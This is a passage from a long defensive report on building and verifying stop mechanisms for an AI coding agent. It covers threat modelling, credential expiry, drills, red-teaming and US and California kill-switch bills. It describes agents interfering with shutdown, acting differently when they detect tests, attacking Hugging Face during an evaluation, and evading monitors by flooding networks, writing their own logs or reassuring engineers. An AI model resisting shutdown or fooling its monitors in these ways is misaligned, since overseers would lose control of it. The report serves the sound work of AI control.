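The stop mechanism can rely on the last line. A block that the hosting provider enforces from its own systems can withstand this agent, and a tester can check that it does. If the company later gives the agent an account for managing the hosting contract, it has to revise the line and probably the mechanism.

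### When a control is worth paying for

Listing the agent does not oblige the company to buy every possible defence. A control against interference pays for itself if the loss it prevents in an average year is larger than its cost. With *n* demands a year, a loss of *L* when a stop fails, and a control that lowers *qs* by some amount, the condition is:

*n* × (reduction in *qs*) × *L* > yearly cost

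Suppose the control costs $50,000 a year, a failed stop would cost the company $20 million, and there is one demand a year. The control breaks even if it lowers *qs* by 50,000/20,000,000 = 0.0025. If it would prevent all interference, it is worth buying whenever *qs* is above 0.0025. When *s* is 0.25, *qs* is above that threshold if the agent interferes in more than one demand in a hundred.

With the earlier illustrative values, *qs* is 0.005 and interference costs the company an average of $100,000 a year. A control that removed all the interference would save twice its price, and one that removed half would break even. For comparison, the second hardware channel lowers the PFD from 0.0088 to 0.00053, which is worth about $165,000 a year on the same assumptions.

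The company doesn't know its own *qs*, but a break-even value asks less of it than a forecast would. It only has to judge which side of the line it is on. The line moves a great deal with the other figures:

| Demands a year | Loss from a failed stop | Break-even *qs* for a $50,000 control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | 0.0025 |
| 1 in two years | $20 million | 0.005 |
| 1 | $2 million | 0.025 |
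| 1 | $100,000 | 0.5 |

The third row applies Chowdhury's advice. If the company removes credentials that the agent does not need, and the worst loss falls from $20 million to $2 million, the control is worth buying only if *qs* is above 0.025. Cutting permissions might take a few days' work and make the $50,000 control unnecessary. Removing the agent's reasons to interfere lowers *q*, and a barrier outside its reach lowers *s*. The three camps are largely arguing about different factors in the same product, and a company can work on all of them. The last row is closer to the support agent, for which an expensive defence of the stop mechanism would almost never be worth the money.

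A company that could not survive a loss of $20 million should spend more than the break-even calculation suggests, because the calculation averages over many years and the company could go bankrupt in the first. The company also has to estimate *qs* both with and without the control, because *qs* depends on the design, as Cox and Brown argued about terrorism.

### How an agent differs from a human insider

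Companies have long experience with dishonest employees, so comparing an agent to one is useful, within limits. The joint guidance warns that governance designed for people does not always transfer to agents, and the NCSC says an agent "does not have common sense or human traits". Fear of prison does not restrain it, and it has no reputation to protect with future employers.

A company can copy an agent, which makes it easier to test than an employee, but the copies share the same weaknesses. If two employees must approve a payment, a thief has to deceive two different people, whereas a text that deceives one copy of an agent will probably deceive the next. The joint guidance suggests approval by several agents for actions of moderate risk, and adds human approval when the stakes are high. If the agents all run on one model, their agreement provides much less protection than agreement among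 the same number of independent reviewers, for the same reason that a third identical channel adds little.

The company can also inspect an agent more closely than it could a human employee. It can record every command the agent gives and every file it opens, and can often read the text in which the model works through a problem. But these records can be hard to use. The six agencies describe them as very large, repetitive and loosely structured, and note that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions. The company may have a complete log and still not know why the agent acted as it did.

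An agent's developers can retrain it or return to an earlier version, much as an employer can warn or dismiss an employee. But retraining weakens the agent's record as evidence. An employer can learn something about a bookkeeper from her twenty years of honest work, because she is the same person this year as last. The coding agent's good record belongs to one version, with one set of tools and the inputs it happened to receive, so the company has to reassess the agent's means, opportunity and motive whenever the version, tools or inputs change.

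## Choosing controls that hold against both failure and opposition

The threat model for the coding agent assumes it has a skilled programmer's abilities and can access everything its credentials allow. The company now has to choose controls that hold against such an agent and also work when a disk fails or an engineer is asleep. Several controls that help with one of these problems make the other worse.

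### What the agent can read, write and influence

The placement of each part of the stop mechanism comes first. If the agent can read a part, it can adapt to it, and if it can write to a part, it can switch it off. It can also influence a part from outside, for example by flooding it with traffic or by sending the duty engineer a reassuring message. In a careless design, the agent can do some of each:

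| Part | What the agent can do | Better placement |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rules | Read and change them, because they are in the code repository | A repository that the agent's credentials don't open |
| Record of actions | Write it | A record made by a separate machine |
| Halting action | Flood the network that carries the command | A separate network and administrator account |
| Final check | Influence the result, because the check runs on the agent's server | The hosting provider's own list of what is running |
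| Duty engineer | Write the explanations the engineer reads | The independent record, shown before the explanation |

Official guidance supports most of the right-hand column. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend isolating agents in environments where they cannot write to logs, and using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. Turner reports that the NCSC wants logs that nobody can alter, where possible. It also suggests routing the agent's requests through a proxy server that adds the credentials, so the agent never holds a key it could copy.

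The company cannot fully remove the agent's influence over what a monitor sees, because the monitor watches actions that the agent chooses. But some records are harder for the agent to influence than others. For example, a proxy's log shows that a request went out, whatever the agent later writes about it.

Hiding the alarm rules has limited value, because an agent can learn a lot about them by seeing which of its actions get interrupted. The network block should therefore hold even if the agent has read the block's configuration. The signs of bad placement are often small, such as a stop command that takes longer when the agent is busy, or a gap in the agent's log for a period that the proxy's log covers. An engineer can also check placement by logging in with the agent's credentials and listing everything they give access to.

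### Which controls need the agent's cooperation

Occupational safety specialists rank controls in five levels, from best to worst: eliminating the hazard, substituting something less dangerous, engineering a barrier, instructing people, and protecting them with equipment such as goggles. The last two depend on what every worker does every day, whereas the first three work even when nobody is paying attention.

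| Level | In a workshop with a saw | For the coding agent | Does it need the agent's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Buy the boards ready cut | Drop the task, or take away a credential | No |
| Substitute | Use a less dangerous saw | Use an ordinary script, or let the agent only propose changes | No |
| Engineer | Fit a guard | Block the network from a separate machine | No |
| Instruct | Put up a sign | Write in the prompt that a stop order overrides every task | Yes |
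| Protect | Wear goggles | Keep backups | Only if the agent can write to them |

The ranking matters more for an agent because of the fourth row. The sign by the saw is meant for the workers, who want to avoid injury, but the rule in the prompt is meant for the agent, which is itself the hazard.

Instructions can also fail without any opposition. According to Turner, the NCSC warns that an agent on a long task may lose important constraints when its software compresses the text the model works from, so critical instructions may need repeating. The agency advises organisations to state when an agent should stop and seek approval, but tells them not to "rely on prompting alone".

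At the top of the ranking, the six agencies suggest considering solutions without an agent, including dropping low-value processes. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A coding agent that can delete customers' records is well outside that limit, and the company should at least ask whether the agent could do the same work on a copy of the data.

The bottom row shows that the workshop ranking does not carry over exactly. A backup in an account that the agent cannot reach works whether or not the agent cooperates, so it is a better control than a rule in the prompt. The company can test its list by crossing out every control that works only if the agent follows instructions, then asking whether the remaining ones would stop the agent.

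### Identical or different channels

Two identical channels protect against a burnt-out card, but they share the same weaknesses. Repeating one check has the same problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic's monitor missed 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials and reliably caught only eight. If each trial had been an independent coin toss, only about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten, so the ten trials did not amount to ten independent checks.

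A second stop channel adds more protection if it cuts off something different from the first and runs under a different administrator account. For example, the company's server could revoke the credentials while the hosting provider blocks the network. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar aim for research systems, that a breach of one workload or supporting service should not by itself be enough to reach the internet.

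Two different channels cost more to maintain than two identical ones, and engineers will know the second channel less well. But even if the second breaks three times as often as the first, the pair's PFD is about 0.0004 if only 1% of the first channel's failures also disable the second. That is still better than the 0.00053 of two identical channels.

The company also has to decide how many channels must agree before the agent halts. This is where safety and security first pull apart, because somebody may want to cause a stop as well as prevent one:

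| Arrangement | Channels to defeat to prevent a stop | Channels to take over to cause a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 | 1 |
| Two, either can stop the agent | 2 | 1 |
| Two, both must agree | 1 | 2 |
| Three, any two can stop the agent | 2 | 2 |

If the channels are identical rather than different, every number in the table is effectively 1. For the coding agent, two different channels, either of which can stop it alone, are probably enough, since a false stop wastes hours and a missed one may cost millions. Three would make sense for an agent that is dangerous to interrupt.

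### Permission that lapses

On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. An agent can also stop by default if its permission expires unless renewed. The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and the NCSC recommends the shortest workable lifetime. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends such credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested in 2024 that AI chips should run only with a valid operating licence.

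Suppose the coding agent's credentials last 15 minutes, and a renewal service extends them only while the monitor is working and nobody has ordered a stop. If the engineer orders a stop and the revocation fails, the agent's access still ends within 15 minutes. Expiry also exposes hidden faults, because if the monitor's server fails, the agent halts and somebody investigates.

The price is false stops. If the renewal service works 99.9% of the time, it is down for 0.001 × 8,760 hours, or nearly nine hours a year, and the agent stops for about that long. The true figure depends on how the outages are spread. An agent that renews halfway through each period always has at least 7.5 minutes left, so short outages do no harm:

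| Credential lifetime | Most changes after a failed revocation | Outage the agent can always survive |
|---|---|---|
| 200 seconds | 10 | 100 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 45 | 7.5 minutes |
| 8 hours | 1,440 | 4 hours |

The middle column uses the earlier rate of one change every 20 seconds. The company can repair only ten changes by hand, so a 15-minute lifetime can back up revocation but not replace it. A 200-second lifetime would meet the limit, but any outage longer than that would stop the agent.

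An adversary can halt the company's work by overloading the renewal service. Frequent false stops also give the agent a reason to look for other credentials. The 15-minute limit doesn't constrain an agent that can issue itself a longer-lived credential. The six agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

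A poor choice of lifetime tends to be visible in the settings. If engineers have raised the lifetime from 15 minutes to a day, the renewal service is probably too unreliable, and the company has lost most of the protection without deciding to give it up.

### What to cut

The company's halting action revokes credentials, blocks the network and ends the process. The NCSC's advice adds a fourth cut. In Turner's account, halting an agent may take more than stopping its process, and organisations should be able to restrict network access quickly and interrupt communication between the agent and the model behind it. Credentials come under the agency's advice on access. The four cuts cover one another's gaps:

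| Cut | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The agent's main program | Other processes, scheduled jobs and anything that supervising software restarts |
| Credentials | New access to the repository and cloud account | Damage on the agent's own server, and open sessions that nobody rechecks |
| Network | Contact with other systems | Local damage, and jobs already running elsewhere |
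| Link to the model | New decisions | Scripts the agent has already started |

Because the model usually runs on the model company's servers, the coding agent's company can cut the link to it for every copy of the agent in one place, even after losing count of the copies. Unless each agent has its own identity, as the NCSC recommends, the cut also stops every other program that uses the same account.

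Strict isolation complicates the fourth cut, which severs the link between the agent and its model. At the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the organisation allows no outside connections and hosts the model itself, so it can't ask an outside provider to cut the link. If the agent and model share a machine, there may be no separate link to cut. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advises running the agent separately from the service that runs the model where possible, which would keep the fourth cut available.

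How much a control stops also matters. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* contrasts a hard stop, which ends connections and revokes keys at once, with a quarantine, which suspends one troubled session so that people can resume it later. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that can stop anything from a single request to a company's whole account. According to Axios, MuleSoft says its stop holds even if an agent tries to evade it, but the article cites no published test results to support this claim.

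A small stop disrupts little, so engineers will use it sooner. But it only works if somebody knows where the trouble is. For the coding agent, a quarantine suits one stuck job whose cause the engineer understands. If revoking a credential has already failed to keep the agent out of a server, the engineer should make all four cuts.

### Who may stop the agent and who may restart it

In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. IT Brew points out that the bill leaves open whether the vendor or the company's own head of IT would halt an AI that is part of a company's software. The coding agent's company should settle this in its contract, before an incident occurs.

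If only the company's duty engineer and head of security can order a stop, the agent keeps running whenever both are unreachable. If all 200 employees can order one, somebody is nearly always awake to do it, but anyone who steals one of their accounts can interrupt the company's work.

The company can get most of both benefits by separating the right to stop the agent from the right to restart it. Any employee can stop it with a single action, while restarting it takes two named people and a written reason. The thief can still cause interruptions, and one two-hour interruption a week would add up to 104 hours a year. But he cannot restart an agent that somebody stopped for good reason, which would be much worse. Each false stop also records the account that ordered it, and the company can withdraw that account's right to stop the agent.

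After a few false stops, managers may want to require a second approval for stops as well. That would save working time but undermine the purpose of the stop mechanism, so it is better to make restarting faster. Somebody on each shift also needs the job of deciding whether to stop, because being allowed to stop a system does not make it anyone's duty, as the escalator accident near Boston showed. The NCSC recommends naming the individuals or groups responsible for an agent's activity.

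The agent can have the right to stop itself. The six agencies recommend that, by default, agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when human approval is necessary. Restarting an agent that has stopped itself should therefore require the same two people.

The company should write its restart conditions before it needs them, when nobody is losing money by waiting. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 offers some examples. After the Hugging Face attack, it examined paused research workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It held back a large training run for longer while it set higher requirements for the training environment, and says it restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company also paused internal access to a model after new kinds of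 failure. It restored limited access only after building new evaluations from those failures and adding monitoring.

### A locked fire door

A *fail-safe* control fails into the state that prevents accidents, and a *fail-secure* control fails into the state that denies access. For example, when the power fails, a fail-safe electric lock on a fire door unlocks, so people can escape, but a burglar who cuts the power can walk in. A fail-secure lock stays locked, which keeps the burglar out but may trap people inside.

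Builders often avoid choosing between a door that unlocks when the power fails and one that stays locked. They fit a bar on the inside that opens the door without electricity, and leave the outside locked. This works because people escaping and burglars go through the door in opposite directions.

The company can do the same with its stop button by separating the right to stop the agent from the right to restart it. Suppose the button is on a web page that requires a login, and the login service fails. If the page is fail-secure, nobody can stop the agent. If it is fail-safe, anyone on the company's internal network can stop the agent, and also restart it if both buttons are on the same page. So the stop button should work without the login service, but the restart button should require it.

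Not every conflict has such a convenient solution. If a monitor has been silent for a minute, halting the agent is usually both safe and secure, since an agent without access can't delete records by mistake or copy them for a thief. But if the agent is halfway through restructuring a database, halting it may leave the data half changed. Letting it finish leaves an unwatched agent with access, which an outsider could bring about just by crashing the monitor at the right moment.

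A database that can undo incomplete changes removes the conflict. Without one, the company can use the equivalent of a category 1 stop, with thirty seconds to finish. An open-ended exception for important work would be a poor choice, because an attacker, or an agent trying to finish its task, could make almost any work look important.

The six agencies recommend both stopping in uncertain situations and "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some functions when others fail. These recommendations can conflict, but the coding agent can follow both if it keeps only functions that can do no damage, such as running tests on its own copy of the code.

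Automatic responses raise the same conflict, because a defensive action can break something. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a framework in which defenders estimate the risk of each action and automate the least risky first, often those that only advise a person. The framework is for AI that defends networks, but its method would also suit the stop mechanism. It is reasonable to automate removing the coding agent's write access for ten minutes, but probably not shutting down the whole hosting account.

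### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

A stop mechanism also needs a default for when its equipment works but people cannot tell whether an alert is real. OpenAI had such a case before the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

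The rule OpenAI published on 18 August places the burden of proof on letting a flagged activity continue. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they "are expected to pause the activity". OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

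This is a fail-safe default for a human decision, and it would probably have changed the outcome in June if that alert had counted as highest priority. According to Axios, OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But because somebody detected the activity in June and let it continue, shifting the burden of proof seems more valuable than paging the team earlier.

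The rule covers only the highest-priority alerts, and people still have to carry out the pause. Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity, so an hour can pass before the pause. The coding agent would make 180 changes in that hour, eighteen times as many as its company can repair.

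The company should therefore reverse the order for its own agent, pausing it first and investigating afterwards. If there is one serious alert a week and each takes 20 minutes to check (both values are illustrative), the agent will be paused for about 17 hours a year. Automatic stops will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI can automatically stop customers' conversations when its monitoring finds a potential problem, and it tells customers that the monitoring may miss issues or flag legitimate activity. The company can tolerate quite a few false alarms because the pauses add up to only about 17 hours a year.

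### Recording the trade-off

Where a conflict remains, somebody has to decide it, and the company should record the decision in a form that a later engineer can check. An entry for the silent monitor might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Situation** | The monitor has been silent for a minute during a database change |
| **Safety requirement** | Data must not stay half changed |
| **Security requirement** | No unwatched agent may keep write access |
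| **Options** | Halt at once; allow thirty seconds; wait for the monitor to return |
| **Choice** | Allow thirty seconds, then halt regardless |
| **Remaining risk** | Up to two more unwatched changes, and now and then a half-finished one to repair |
| **Accepted by** | The heads of engineering and security, by name |
| **Reopen when** | The agent, database or monitor changes, or a database change takes longer than thirty seconds |

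An entry should describe the rejected options as carefully as the chosen one. If an engineer wants to extend the thirty seconds to ten minutes because a larger database needs the time, she can see from the full entry that the extension would allow 30 unwatched changes instead of two, and that the head of security has to agree to it. An entry that says only that the company balanced safety and security would be useless to her.

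## Testing the stop mechanism and keeping the result valid

The coding agent's company has chosen its controls and recorded which risks its managers accept, but its engineers still have to test whether the stop works. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, which found that 79% of organisations lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so the figure deserves some caution.

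### What a run of clean drills establishes

The company's yearly proof test is a single stop drill. It can reveal a burnt-out network card, but it gives only weak evidence of how often stops fail, because a mechanism that fails 90% of the time still has a 10% chance of passing.

Repetition makes the evidence stronger. If the true failure rate is *p* and the drills are independent, the chance that all *n* of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

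(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Integrity level with the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1 |
| 300 | 1% | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 |

Confirming the two-channel PFD of 0.00053 this way would take about 5,700 drills without a failure. One failure in 300 drills raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%. The engineers will presumably repair the cause, but the repaired mechanism is a new one, so the count starts again.

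The drills also have to be independent, but if the company runs 300 in a week, they all use the same network card. A card that works in the first drill has only about one chance in 3,000 of failing later that week, so the other 299 drills add almost nothing to what the company knows about cards. They do test whatever varies between drills, such as what the agent is doing when the stop arrives. The company therefore needs both the drills and the PFD calculation.

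Engineers can automate most of a drill and run it on copies of the agent, but they can't automate the duty engineer's decision. The earlier calculation assumed that the duty engineer misses one alarm in a hundred. To support that figure, the duty engineer would have to face 300 alarms that they believe are real and miss none of them. At one alarm a week, that would take nearly six years.

### When the agent can tell a drill from a real demand

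Unlike a network card, an AI agent may behave differently in a drill than in an emergency, because language models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which makes the problem worse for tests of coding agents. Newer models may well do better.

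An AI system can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, but Financial Express mentions research, covered by Computerworld, suggesting that some systems behaved differently when they knew somebody was monitoring them. In the experiment with several agents, the agents interfered less with routine shutdowns, so a company that runs its drill at the same hour every night may be testing its agent under unusually favourable conditions.

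Suppose the agent recognises 90% of drills and never interferes in those. Only about 30 of the 300 clean drills are then evidence about a real demand, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 10%. If the agent recognises 99%, only three drills count and the bound is 63%. The company can't correct for this because it doesn't know what percentage of drills the agent recognises. If the agent recognises every drill, running more of them adds no evidence about a real demand.

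The company can make drills much harder to recognise by halting the agent at random moments during its ordinary work, so that each drill is a real stop for the agent. This uses some working time, and a drill still differs from an emergency, in which the agent is already doing something harmful. The results therefore support a useful claim about ordinary stops, but the company would also like one that covers emergencies.

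The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the agent stays the same during and after the drills. If engineers rewrite its instructions until it passes, they select instructions that do well in those drills, perhaps for reasons that do not apply elsewhere. They can check for this by testing the agent on held-back scenarios that nobody used when making repairs.

### What adversarial testing adds

Drills test the stop on a sample of ordinary demands. In adversarial testing, skilled testers search for the conditions, however rare, under which the stop fails. This is usually called *red-teaming*, which the draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines as structured testing that uses an adversarial method in a controlled environment and simulates real-world conditions.

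The test result is the amount of effort needed to defeat the stop mechanism, and it cannot be converted into a failure rate. Suppose two testers holding the agent's credentials take ten working days, or 160 hours between them, to find a way to keep the agent running. The company then knows roughly how much work this takes, and can calculate that five copies of an equally skilled agent working round the clock would put in the same hours in 32 hours. It still doesn't know how often a real agent would try to find such a method or succeed. Likewise, the share of simulated attacks that Anthropic's monitor missed is not its miss rate for attacks in general, because testers designed those attacks for the purpose.

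A test that finds no way past the stop is harder to interpret than one that does, because an intern could report the same result after an afternoon as an experienced team after three months. The testers should therefore state their experience, the hours they spent, the access they had and how much they knew about the design. They should have at least everything that the threat model assumes the agent has, including the source code and the calendars it can read.

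The company can also measure how good its testers are. Suppose an engineer plants ten weaknesses in a copy of the mechanism, and the testers find six of them along with three real ones. If real weaknesses are as hard to find as planted ones, the testers have found about 60% of the real ones too, which implies five in total and two still undiscovered. Two is probably an underestimate, because the planted weaknesses are all ones that somebody at the company could think of.

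A copy of the agent can do some of this testing cheaply. But if the copy fails to defeat the stop mechanism, it may lack the ability or may not have tried hard enough, so the company should not rely on the copy alone.

### A stand-down drill for the coding agent

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost all access and ceased all activity. The drill has to include agents working as a team, because testing them singly can miss what they can do together. The article also argues that agents should have no system access until the organisation is sure they will obey an order to stop. No number of drills can provide that certainty, so a more practical rule would be to widen the agent's access in steps, with a successful drill before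 each one.

For the coding agent's drill, the engineers copy the customer database and set up the monitor to treat any change to one table as harmful. They give the agent a task that leads it to change that table. They also schedule a harmless job in the agent's account that writes the time to a file at midnight. The drill then measures the following:

| Quantity | How the engineers measure it | Requirement |
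|---|---|---|
| Time from the first harmful change to the alarm | A clock on a machine the agent cannot reach | At most 20 seconds |
| Time from the alarm to the halt | The same clock | At most 180 seconds, including 60 for the halting action |
| Remaining access | They try every credential the agent has held or issued, and every session it left open | Nothing works |
| Work continuing elsewhere | The hosting provider's list of what is running, and the midnight file | Nothing runs, and the file stays empty |
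| Behaviour of other agents | A separate record of what they do with the halted agent's processes, credentials and tasks | No agent restarts it or takes over its task |
| Protection against restarting | One person tries to restart the agent alone | The attempt fails |

The two time limits add up to 200 seconds, in which the agent can make ten changes, the company's limit. Suppose 19 of 20 drills take about two minutes and one takes 260 seconds. The average is well within the limit, but the agent makes 13 changes in the slow drill. With one failure in 20 drills, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 22%, so the engineers should find out what happened in the slow drill before they report an average.

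The test of several agents should use agents that have worked together, and as many as the company normally runs, because familiarity and numbers both increased interference in the experiment. The engineers first stop one agent while the others continue, and in a later drill stop them all at once. With several agents, a stop can fail even if none of them opposes it, because a second agent may pick up the unfinished task from a shared list and make the same harmful changes as the first.

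### Changes that void a result

A test result applies to the system that the engineers tested. A model upgrade can open a gap in the stop mechanism immediately, and smaller changes can void part of the evidence:

| Change | Results that no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Everything that depends on the agent's behaviour | All drills and the full adversarial test |
| New tool | Remaining access, work elsewhere, adversarial results | Those drills, and an adversarial test of the tool |
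| New permission or credential | The same, and the agent's entry in the threat model | The same, after revising the entry |
| New instructions to the agent | The rate of interference in drills | Drills during ordinary work |
| New alarm rule or threshold | Time to the alarm, and the share of attacks caught | Alarm drills and designed attacks |
| More agents on a project | Results for several agents | The drill with the larger group |
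| New network card of the same type | None of the behavioural results | One functional test |

Adversarial test results can also go out of date when the company changes nothing. If researchers publish a new way to hijack agents through documents, earlier tests by people who did not know about it lose much of their value. Johnson and Kelly note that nobody has a clear method for taking new security threats into account during operation without re-evaluating the whole system. Several major security patches can appear before a full re-evaluation is finished.

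With the table, the company repeats only the tests that a change affects. If a drill takes ten minutes, 300 drills take 50 hours, or one hour on 50 copies of the agent, which is practical after every upgrade. The full adversarial test takes two testers ten days, which is too much work to repeat after every small change to the instructions. The company might reserve it for new models and spend a single day on adversarial testing of each new tool or permission.

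### A safety case that includes an opponent

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) proposed making it *security-informed* by examining how security affects each part of the argument. Johnson and Kelly cite this 2013 paper for the point that a safety argument deserves little confidence if nobody has considered security.

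Given a claim that the stop worked in 300 drills, a safety engineer would ask whether 300 is enough and whether the drills were independent. A security engineer would ask whether the agent knew they were drills and whether it could write to the results file, since write access would make the statistics very weak evidence that the stop works.

For the coding agent, the main claim might be that the agent halts before it has made more than ten harmful changes. A sketch of the case, with illustrative evidence, could look like this:

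| Supporting claim | Evidence against failure | Evidence against opposition |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises the alarm within 20 seconds | Times from 300 drills | Results for designed attacks, from a record the agent cannot write |
| The engineer orders a stop within two minutes | Unannounced alarms | Unannounced alarms that come with a reassuring message from the agent |
| The halting action works | A PFD of 0.00053 and 300 clean drills | 160 hours of testing with the agent's credentials and no way found past the network block |
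| Nothing continues afterwards | The provider's list and the midnight file | Testers try to leave work running and fail |
| The evidence is still current | A log of changes to the system | A monthly review of newly published attacks |

The safety evidence and the security evidence do not combine into one number. Johnson and Kelly write that uncertainty in estimating risks has ruled out a single meaningful measure for both, and they suggest using likelihoods to decide how much confidence a system needs. The company can still report that the halting action fails in fewer than 1% of ordinary demands, with 95% confidence, and that two experienced testers could not defeat it in 160 hours. If the testers had defeated it in an afternoon, 3,000 drills without a failure would not make up for that, given what the threat model assumes about this agent.

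Johnson and Kelly prefer separate safety and security arguments, with fixed points at which the two teams exchange information. They observe that security teams are often much smaller and cannot attend every meeting. A company with a few engineers can probably manage one shared case, provided it keeps the document where the agent can't read it.

### What lawmakers ask for

In 2026, US lawmakers made several proposals that would legally require parts of this work. All of them would leave much of the testing to later rules or to the companies.

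Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill would require developers to keep the ability to halt their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident, and would then have to verify, for example by audit or inspection, that the company had complied. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2 million a day for lacking the capability and $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

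The bill explicitly covers an agent that opposes the stop, since its list of incidents includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction and a system's concealment of its actions from a shutdown mechanism. But companies would only have to report such an incident within 15 days. The draft of 13 July does not require them to run drills or show that the switch works against opposition. A company would also not be in violation if it corrected a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it, but a company that never tests its switch may not discover a defect until it needs to use the switch.

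The draft excludes incidents during red-teaming and other structured testing, which lets companies test without reporting every failed stop. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a company in the same position could argue that the exclusion applied.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to the coding agent's situation because it concerns organisations that run agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) announced the bill on 3 September, while *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) says it was introduced on 9 September. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for finding agents on a network, verifying who operates them, monitoring them and revoking their access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would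 have to build in these safeguards, and other organisations would receive guidance. According to the sponsor's summary, monitoring would detect agents that exceed their approved limits, which would include an agent that works around a block. The summary does not mention agents that interfere with the revocation itself.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the companies decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would reach ordinary software, such as programs that help doctors prescribe drugs. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an emergency-button bill in the House on 24 September, ITPro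 reports. Kennedy argued about models that escape human control, so he clearly had in mind models that resist being stopped, but neither sponsor's public case included a test for such resistance. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had already described the chance of action before the November elections as "essentially shut".

California has gone furthest on verifying stop mechanisms. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists among the ideas under review a kill switch for the most advanced models, which an independent organisation would regularly verify. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order itself did not require companies to install one. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill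 that would have required a full shutdown capability.

The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes independent testing throughout a model's development and use, verified protocols for shutting models down, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. These are still recommendations, and legislators can propose bills from 7 December.

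Ongoing verification suits a system that needs retesting after every upgrade. Whether it would cover an agent that resists being stopped depends on the standards the state writes, because a developer could demonstrate a shutdown on a cooperative model. The choice of verifier also matters. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies. The experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. This would especially help adversarial testing, where an auditor can please the company by not searching hard enough to find problems.

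Most of these proposals would bind the model's developer, so they would affect the coding agent's company mainly as a customer. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that a shutdown order could disrupt work overnight. The agent's company should therefore add another drill in which it cuts the link to the model without warning and checks which of the agent's scripts keep running.
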